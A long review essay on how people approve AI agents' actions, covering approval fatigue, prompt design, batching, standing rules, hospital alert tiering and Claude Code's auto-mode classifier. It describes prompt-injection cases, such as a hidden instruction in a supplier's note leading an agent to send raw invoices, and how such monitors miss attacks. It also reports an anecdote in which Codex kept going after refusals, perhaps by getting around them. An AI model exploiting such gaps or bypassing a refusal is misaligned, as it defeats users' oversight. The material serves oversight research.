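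The day after the announcement, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, commented that asking people to click "OK" every few steps was clearly not going to make them safe. He also noted that the automated reviewer missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. The human side of the experiment would be more persuasive if researchers with no commercial interest in the result repeated it, placed the dangerous command at a random point, and let people work on their own projects.

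### What users say they check

The testers' behaviour looks very different from what users report about themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, most respondents said that they look harder at risky requests. 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator access, and 23.4% said they would never let it delete files. One interviewee had stopped to question an agent that asked to delete the whole C drive. People who behaved this way should refuse far more than the one in seven clearly dangerous commands that the testers refused.

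The two studies had different participants, so the contrast does not prove that the survey answers were wrong. Even if respondents answered sincerely, the habits they described could give little protection. A user who means to examine every risky request, such as a deletion, must first recognize the risk, and a glance may not reveal it. A third of respondents said that they skim requests, and others look mainly at one part, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

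Wu and colleagues asked about approval more directly and found less caution. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The developers were most careful with requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% said they often approved this way, and least careful with requests to use the internet or connected tools, at 36%.

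Wu and colleagues also asked how carefully people review the code that agents write. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of it, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who are careful with code can therefore still be inattentive to prompts. Developers may put their effort into the code because they can go back to it after the session. However, a command that copies a password to another computer may leave no trace in the code.

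Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. The four included destructive commands and access to sensitive files. These developers may simply be more careful, though careful code review in general was not associated with a lower chance of such approvals.

Developers who knew about the dangers did not review actions more closely either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These results are some evidence against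 the idea that people approve quickly because they believe nothing can go wrong. But the causation could run the other way, since developers who give their agents more freedom probably see more problems. Wu and colleagues treat all these associations as exploratory.

Both surveys rely on respondents' memory. In the second, Wu and colleagues excluded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because the person had finished implausibly fast.

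Catch rates may also overstate what refusals achieve. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task. The interviewee could not tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

### Prompts that nobody could judge

Someone who read the planted command could have recognised the danger, but many real prompts do not include enough information for that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the example of prompts that ask whether to allow "this action" without any context, which leaves the user "essentially guessing".

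*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from public bug reports. In 158, someone had suffered confirmed harm, and the rest describe attacks or weaknesses. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be undone. The paper identifies the user's review as a cause in 105 reports, though most reports have several causes, and failures of the harness (218) and the model (168) were more common.

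Of those 105 reports, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not tell the user enough, so six involved both. These counts do not show that fatigue does more damage than uninformative prompts, because in the 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts and so had none to approve carelessly. Those cases are evidence of fatigue only if the users had turned the prompts off because there were too many, which is the paper's explanation.

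The classification also has no category for someone who saw a clear prompt and approved it without reading it. Such people may be reluctant to describe their mistake in public, and an outside reader could rarely identify the mistake from a bug report. Because every report begins with a problem, the collection leaves out the occasions when a prompt prevented a problem. The reports establish that opaque prompts contribute to real damage, but not how much of the damage comes from inattention.

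*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* separates the two causes better, because it varied the information on the screen while everyone answered the same small number of requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the action is forbidden.

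Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions. Each person used one of four displays, with twenty people per display. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

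| Display | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33.2 s |

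Fatigue can hardly explain why people in the first row approved 55% of the forbidden actions. They had answered at most a dozen requests after two for practice, and forbidden actions were as common as legitimate ones. They approved so many mainly because the display did not show what was wrong with them. Better information cut the share approved by more than half.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The final step, which only reorganised them, reduced forbidden approvals by an estimated 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on several steps, people did equally badly with the last two displays, approving seven of 30 forbidden actions on each.

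The first row may overstate the problem for coding agents. Its display showed neither the exact action nor the user's instruction, whereas a person running a coding agent sees the command and usually remembers what they asked for. The display in the second row is closer to an ordinary command prompt. But the volunteers were judging someone else's instruction in an invented scenario, so the results in the table can't be used to predict how often developers approve harmful commands.

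The better display also took about twice as long to use. At the median times, 200 requests would take about 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the linked facts. In the earlier example, where a dangerous action takes four hours to repair, the extra 17 seconds per request are worthwhile only if more than about one request in 260 is dangerous. According to the paper, habituation will probably become the main risk when violations are rare. A display that helps people make a dozen decisions could therefore add to their burden over several hundred, unless the system also asks for approval less often.

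More information does not guarantee better judgement. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they read the usual list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the original request.

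### Whether using agents erodes the skill to oversee them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents weakens overseers' ability to judge a request, even when the request is clear and they are paying attention. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less its operator practises that work and follows what is happening, yet the operator still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Similarly, to judge a request, an agent's user needs to know the task, the agent's plan and what it has already done, but they lose touch with all of these by handing over the work.

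This work offers no new measurements. It draws partly on research on automation and generative AI, which it cites as evidence of lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. One study recorded brain activity while people wrote essays and found less connectivity in those who used a language model. Interviews with experienced developers are closer to the subject. They found that developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and took passing tests as proof that code was correct. Developers also described feeling distant from the code they had to review.

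This makes the argument plausible, but none of the evidence measures the most important step, whether oversight itself makes people worse at judging requests. Reduced brain activity during a task does not show a lasting loss of skill. The developers' shortcuts might come from a lack of time, or from a reasonable judgement that the tests are good. Researchers would have to test how well the same people judge requests before and after months of using agents, and compare them with others who kept doing the work by hand. The slogan also conflates approving requests with no longer doing the task. On Bainbridge's account, people lose skill because they stop doing the task, which would happen even if the agent never asked them anything.

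A rest or a shorter queue might restore a tired overseer's attention, but neither would bring back knowledge they have lost. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI.

They also answer the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that an agent demands much more of people than a search engine does, because it asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan rather than evaluate a set of results. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply shows that the task is harder, but not that people fail to improve at it with practice. They also dispute that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, arguing that users rarely study explanations in detail and that a fluent but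 wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust.

Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive concern is a possible feedback loop, which they do not claim to have observed in an agent. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval. If tired or deskilled users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, a system trained on those approvals could learn to produce more of it, which would make careful review even harder.

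They suggest detecting such a decline by tracking how long reviews take and how often users disagree with the agent, but both measures are as ambiguous as a rising approval rate. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output, which would reveal a decline but not whether fatigue or lost skill had caused it. A tester could distinguish the two by planting the same errors at the start of a rested person's day and again after several hours of requests.

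## Trials of asking less often: grouped requests and standing rules

If people approve dangerous actions partly because they get requests too often, one remedy is to send requests less often. Software can deliver requests at set times or combine several actions into one request, and overseers can write standing rules before the agent starts.

### Requests at set times

The best evidence on timing comes from phone notifications, which interrupt people without asking them to approve anything. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) followed 237 smartphone owners in India for three weeks. During the first week, everyone's notifications arrived as usual. For the next two, the researchers randomly assigned each person to have an app deliver notifications as usual, hourly, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.) or never. Participants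 could still open any app to look for messages.

| Average self-rating | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention (1 to 5) | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Stress (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Productivity (1 to 7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Sense of missing important notifications (1 to 7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

Delivering notifications three times a day helped most. People on that schedule also unlocked their phones about a third less often than people who received notifications as usual, though they worried more about missing something. The paper's abstract lists "lower productivity" among the effects, but the results show the opposite. Hourly delivery made people feel less interrupted but otherwise had little effect. People who received no notifications were more anxious and no more attentive.

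Fitz and colleagues measured attention and wellbeing, almost entirely through self-ratings. They did not test whether people handled their messages better when they arrived in timed batches. They also compared the groups on more than two dozen measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The experiment supports batching as a relief from interruptions, but it doesn't show that batching approval requests would make the approvals more informative.

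Timed delivery would also delay the agent. With deliveries at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m., a request that arises at a random moment during the day waits three hours on average. An agent that needs approval for each step before it can propose the next would complete three steps a day. Hourly delivery would cut the average wait to half an hour, but that schedule had little benefit. Set times therefore suit requests that don't hold up other work, such as publishing something the agent has finished.

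### Plans and single prompts

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, so that one request covers many intended actions. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of prompts for single actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more.

That may be true, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. A plan might use a software library the user dislikes, or do more than the user wanted. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not started and can revise it. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with.

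Grouping alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a plan has 16 steps and the user objects to each with a probability of 3%, the same as for a single prompt. If the objections are independent, the user will object to at least one step in 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), without reading any step more carefully. Real objections are not independent, and Anthropic does not say how long plans usually are, but a request with more actions still gives people more to object to.

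A better test would plant a dangerous step in some plans and leave the others unchanged. If users rejected 39% of the safe plans and 60% of the dangerous ones, an approval would have a likelihood ratio of 0.66. If they rejected 39% of both, the ratio would be 1, and an approval would be no evidence that a plan was safe, even if the rejections looked thoughtful.

Unlike single prompts, a plan shows the overseer the steps together, so the overseer has a chance of noticing a harmful sequence like the one with the copied invoices. However, the commands the agent later runs may differ from the plan.

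### Batch size in code review

Programmers have long used a form of grouped approval. They submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. A single approval covers the whole set, which may span dozens of files.

A common rule of thumb limits a review to 200 lines of code, or 400 at most. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* based these limits on the number of defects reviewers found per line, which fell as the amount of code grew. But that number depends on both how many defects the code contained and how carefully people read it. Experiments with planted defects avoid this problem, and in one, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli found that reviews were significantly more effective for small changes.

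The position of a problem within a batch also matters. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change to five files. They planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) tested smaller batches directly by giving 28 developers the same changes, with three planted defects, either as one pull request or as two.

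| Experiment | Arrangement | Planted defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Fregnan and colleagues, unchecked special case | In the first file | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| | In the last file | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Fregnan and colleagues, missing "break" statement | In the first file | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| | In the last file | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| di Biase and colleagues | One pull request | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| | Two pull requests | 17 of 42 (40%) |

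A file's position clearly affected whether participants found the first defect, but the smaller difference for the second could be due to chance. Participants kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them said that position had not influenced whether they found each defect. If position has this effect with only five short files, reviewers could easily miss a dangerous action near the end of a long list.

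Splitting the change did not help people find more defects, but the experiment was small, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 14. Splitting did reduce false alarms, from six to one. Reviewers took about the same total time either way. The whole change was only about 100 lines long, already well within the traditional limit, so the result is weak evidence about whether breaking up very large batches helps.

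Records from real projects cover a wider range of change sizes. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the share of useful comments also falls as a change touches more files.

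Changes that drew fewer comments did not consistently have more bugs. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request that changed it was a bug fix. By this rough measure, the bug rate was above 60% for changes to two or three files, 35% for changes to ten, and above 59% for changes to more than 20. Falling attention cannot explain the whole pattern, because it should make the smallest changes the safest. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. These associations are all weak, and people may choose different batch sizes for different kinds of work.

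### When the number of code changes doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. Active developers opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

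The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if the heavier load had made reviewers careless, because more bad changes would have got through. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix within two weeks than to open a new feature.

The way people reviewed code did change, however.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
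|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This fits the earlier model, in which an overseer reads a fixed number of requests carefully and approves the rest unread, but reviewers may also have read the code carefully and found nothing that needed comment. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, so reviewers were evidently not approving all AI-written code unread.

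The flat reversal rate is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't show that human approvals stayed informative. Automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the code may have contained fewer errors. A reversal also requires someone to notice a fault and choose to undo the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues call their measures coarse and say hidden defects could have accumulated.

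Reviewers at other organisations also leave fewer comments per line than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. For changes with no sign of AI, the figure was 46%, although the share of these changes that received a human review stayed at about 80%. Comments per line can fall because people read less closely, because the changes are longer, or because the code is better.

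### Twenty actions and one button

Suppose an agent puts 20 actions into one request, and one of them is dangerous. As in the earlier examples, an overseer who reads carefully catches 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly refuses 2% of safe ones. The outcome depends on how much of the list the overseer reads and whether they can refuse one action without refusing the rest.

| What the overseer does | Chance that the dangerous action goes ahead | Safe actions stopped, of 19 |
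|---|---|---|
| Reads all 20 and refuses actions one by one | 10% | 0.4 |
| Reads all 20 and refuses the whole list if any action looks dangerous | 7% | 17.7 |
| Reads five, then approves the rest | 78% | 0.1 |
| Presses "approve all" without reading | 100% | 0 |

An overseer who reads only five of the 20 actions in a group, and perhaps refuses one, has made some effort but still usually lets the dangerous action through. Pressing "approve all" also takes far less effort than dismissing 20 separate prompts, and it gives an inattentive overseer only one chance to notice something odd instead of 20.

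An all-or-nothing choice also changes what a sensible overseer should do. In the earlier example, a dangerous action takes four hours to repair and a safe one saves five minutes, so a single action is worth approving only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 2% (5/245). If 19 safe actions come with it, refusing the request also gives up the 95 minutes they would have saved. Approving the group is then better on average unless the chance of danger exceeds about 41% (100/245), so an overseer could strongly suspect one of the actions and still have good reason to approve them all.

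This problem largely disappears if the overseer can refuse one action and approve the rest, or if the agent can immediately resubmit the other 19. Fregnan and colleagues suggest showing the most problematic files first, and Rahman and colleagues suggest marking the files that no reviewer has commented on. Designers of approval requests could use both ideas, but neither group tested whether they help reviewers find more defects.

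### Rules written before the agent starts

A standing rule could avoid these difficulties by settling some decisions before the agent acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for: buying travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, phoning the airport, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and announcing the trip publicly.

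One group answered a prompt for every action. For a second group, an AI model had sorted the actions in advance. It let eight of the required actions run automatically and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

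| | Prompt for every action | Automated sorting | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules removed about seven prompts per person, but after adjustment, the people who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who answered every prompt (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated sorting, though that difference was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, nearly all of the required actions went ahead.

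Automated sorting did not make people more discerning either. It raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%, which should have made users more willing to refuse. They blocked slightly less than the group that saw every action, though the six-point gap could easily be chance. The session had only 18 actions, so fatigue had little time to develop in any group, and sorting may have had little of it to relieve.

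### Why the rules blocked so little

The main reason is that most of the rules still required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Almost half of them chose "ask" in all four categories. Every private-data action in the test was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category. Their choice was reasonable, since they couldn't know what the assistant would propose.

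The 35 people in this group faced 245 instances of overreach in total. Their "never" rules stopped 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 appeared as prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, or two-thirds.

Those approvals account for the whole shortfall. If participants had approved the 199 prompts at the same 40.3% rate as the group that saw every action, their rules and refusals together would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the 59.6% that group blocked.

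It is less clear why they approved so much. They spent an average of 9.0 seconds on each prompt, compared with 7.9 in the group that saw every action, so they were not rushing. Some may have liked what the assistant offered. All 31 people who saw the prompt about phoning the airport approved it, and travel insurance can be a sensible purchase, so people who approved overreach had not necessarily missed a danger. But preference does not fully explain the approvals, because participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do something they had said before the test that the assistant should never do. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they already had the assistant under control, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

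In these results, only the people who had written rules explicitly approved most of the overreach, which corrects the summary by Salerno and colleagues that people in general did so. People who saw a prompt for every action refused most of the overreach and approved 94% of the required actions. They were 0.43 times as likely to approve overreach as a required action (the likelihood ratio of an approval).

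The way people entered the groups weakens the comparison. Yan at first assigned them at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 participants from before this change, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 had written rules. If each person had an equal chance of joining any of the three groups, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 600 times. More people may have given up on the version with rules, and those who stayed may have differed from the rest.

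The test took about 11 minutes, and no one risked their own money or messages. It can't show how rules would perform over months, when a prompt for every action might become tiring. It also understates the time rules would save. Writing them took about 31 seconds and answering prompts then took 98, compared with 142 seconds when people answered every prompt. On a second similar day, the rules would already exist and would save about 44 seconds.

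Yan proposes that software should show people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it. It could also suggest narrower rules based on their answers, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. Narrower rules would probably help, since three of the four categories included both wanted and unwanted actions. But basing rules on past approvals risks treating habit as preference, as Salerno and colleagues warned.

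Even a firm rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort agents' tools into categories, and tested it on 120 tools. With a "never" rule in place, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it asked the user about cases it was unsure of, the share it missed fell to 11%, but the share of needless interruptions rose to 7%. These errors did not affect the participants, whose actions Yan had categorised by hand.

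### The rules that developers write

People who use coding agents every day often write rules without being told to, and their rules tend to be much more permissive. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule allowing shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to Anthropic, that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

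Many of these rules set almost no limit. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and that another 43% have one covering interpreters, programs that run whatever code they receive. A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` names only one tool but lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends passwords to another computer. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users, which would mean nearly everyone who had written a rule had an almost unlimited one, or only of users with a rule, which would mean about half did.

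The contrast with Yan's participants probably depends partly on when people write the rules. Yan's participants chose theirs before they had seen any prompts, so "ask" seemed to have no drawback. A developer usually writes a rule after many interruptions, and the broadest rule removes the most prompts. If so, fatigue could reduce safety even among people who no longer see any prompts, because it led them to allow too much in advance. Anthropic's figures can't confirm this, since they don't relate the rules to the number of prompts each user had answered. Some of these developers may also work in a sandbox, where a broad rule does less harm.

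The value of a standing rule depends on how well it separates safe actions from dangerous ones. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 actions were dangerous and the overseer could read 50 carefully. If a rule allows 600 actions that are all safe, the share of dangerous actions among the other 400 rises from 1% to 2.5%, and the overseer catches 1.1 on average instead of 0.45. If a rule for Python instead allows 600 actions, six of them dangerous, the overseer still sees 600 fewer prompts, but the share of dangerous actions among the rest stays at 1%. The overseer still catches 0.45 on average, and the six dangerous actions covered by the rule run with no chance of refusal.

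A rule for shell commands has to distinguish between individual actions, unlike a browser-level cookie choice, and a rule that checks only the first word of a command can't do this. In the mode where an automated reviewer checks Claude Code's actions, Anthropic suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because such a rule would let commands skip the check. The user's settings don't change, and the rule applies again when the user switches to another mode.

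## Trials of sorting requests by risk

Risk tiering means rating each action by the harm it could do, whereas a standing rule gives the same answer to every action that matches a pattern. Tiering is meant to send the overseer fewer requests, with a higher share of dangerous ones. But if the filter wrongly lets a dangerous action through, no human sees it, as happened with two of the ten dangerous actions in the earlier example of a good filter. Hospitals have sorted drug alerts by severity since at least 2004, much longer than anyone has sorted the actions of AI agents.

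### Tiered alerts in two hospitals

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) examined 71,350 alerts issued at two American teaching hospitals in the year to February 2005. Both hospitals used the same service to detect drug interactions, but only one displayed its alerts differently according to severity.

| Alerts that doctors complied with | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
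|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure doesn't measure attention, because the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital were "hard stops", which did not let the doctor continue with the order. A hard stop works like a standing rule that forbids an action. Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) reports that only 0.2% of that hospital's alerts, about 64 of 31,876, were hard stops, so they hardly affected the overall figure. The informative comparison is between 29% and 10% for moderately severe alerts.

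A presentation slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes that gap to less alert fatigue at the tiered hospital, which interrupted its doctors less often. That may be right, but the study compared only two hospitals, and their doctors, patients and working habits also differed. Any of these differences could have produced the gap, regardless of how many alerts the study counted. Compliance also does not measure how often doctors caught real problems, because some alerts deserved an override.

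Hard stops have their own risk, because the doctor can't correct a mistaken severity rating. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes an alert that was close to a hard stop and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

### Why a later review found no benefit from tiering

Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles published between 2007 and 2017. They counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription. Hospitals had tried tiering alerts, adding shortcuts for common corrections, and requiring a reason for each override. Of the redesigns, only matching alerts to clinical roles appeared to raise acceptance by prescribers. This usually meant sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the doctor.

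The evidence for that exception is limited. Among the 22 studies that checked patients' charts for changes, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice in pop-ups that interrupted them and 62% of the advice that reached them in other ways. The second group included only seven studies. Four involved pharmacists, two used fax or post, and in one the doctor asked for the check. Hussain and colleagues compared the two groups with a statistical test, but judged the benefit of using pharmacists by looking at a graph of the results.

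The review and the two-hospital study conflict less than they seem to. Hussain and colleagues excluded hard stops because they wanted to know how prescribers respond when free to choose. They also excluded studies that overhauled a whole alert system but reported acceptance only for the most urgent alerts. Under these rules, the 100% acceptance rate would not count as evidence for tiering, but the difference between 29% and 10% acceptance would.

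"Tiering" also covers different designs. Some systems let only higher-tier alerts interrupt doctors, while others interrupt for every alert and vary only its colour and label. Brigham and Women's Hospital went from the first design to the second when it changed its ordering software in 2015. In its outpatient clinics, acceptance of moderately severe interaction alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Acceptance fell even for identical pairs of drugs, for example from 29.6% to 8.9% for the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach medicine omeprazole. The weaker tiering was only one possible cause, since the timing of alerts had also changed and doctors could now override several with one click. Still, labelling an alert as severe did not guarantee that doctors would heed it.

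One way to sort alerts is to have a pharmacist screen them. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* reports how this worked for a hospital pharmacy team that received 3,612 technically valid alerts.

| | Critical alerts | Noncritical alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts | 1,554 | 2,058 |
| Pharmacist advised the doctor | 594 (38%) | 476 (23%) |
| Doctor accepted the advice | 423 (71%) | 276 (58%) |

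Doctors received 1,070 pieces of advice instead of 3,612 alerts, and accepted 699 pieces, about two-thirds of the advice. If the hospital had simply switched off its noncritical alerts, it would have lost 276 of those 699, or 39%. Some of the 276 probably concerned minor problems, but a doctor thought each one worth acting on.

### Switching off the lowest tier

Several hospitals have tested a crude form of sorting by risk. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after it. It also analyzes orders that triggered only one alert separately, because in those cases it is clear which alert the doctor was responding to.

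| Kind of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors may not have become more attentive. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the same mix of alerts would have given a combined rate of 2.1% before the change, which is what the hospital observed. The study acknowledges that it might have found no difference if it had been able to compare severe alerts alone. The hospital had also hoped that doctors would pay more attention to other kinds of alert, but there is no sign that they did.

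The number of interaction alerts that led a doctor to cancel an order fell by 223 over five months. Nobody checked how many of those cancellations had protected a patient.

Brigham's clinics provide a better test because the hospital reported each tier separately, so a change in the mix of tiers can't explain a rise within each one. In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe interaction alerts, which halved the number that interrupted doctors. Over the next six months, acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle tier. Although there was no comparison group, this is some of the most direct evidence from hospitals that doctors respond more to the remaining alerts when there are fewer poor ones. The gain was small compared with the fall in acceptance when the software changed, and doctors still overrode almost nine in ten of the most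 severe alerts.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units measured which drugs patients received rather than how doctors responded to alerts. Between September 2018 and September 2019, the units switched one after another, in random order, to a system that gave alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. The analysis covered 9,887 patients. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the new system reduced the rate of high-risk combinations by 12% (95% interval 5% to 18%).

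This is the strongest result in favour of sorting, but only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four were presumably getting alerts for the first time, so part of the benefit may have come from adding good alerts rather than removing poor ones. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the researchers have published lists of the combinations that do and do not deserve an alert in intensive care, so that other units can make the same change.

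### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode applies the same idea to an AI agent, with software doing the pharmacist's job. As Anthropic described the first version, each proposed action goes through up to four steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, are on a fixed safe list and run at once. The user's own narrow rules also apply here.
2. Edits to files inside the project run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
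3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that judges whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The first stage gives a bare yes or no, and its instructions are to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, since an attacker could hide instructions there. A separate program scans that content for signs of an attack. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script would do. The classifier has more than twenty default rules about what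 to block, covering irreversible deletion, sending data outside the company, weakening security and bypassing review.

Unlike the hospital systems, Anthropic's auto mode usually returns a risky action to the agent, with a reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. The first version involved the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user therefore doesn't see the actions that the filter passes or most of those it blocks.

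### What the second stage gains and loses

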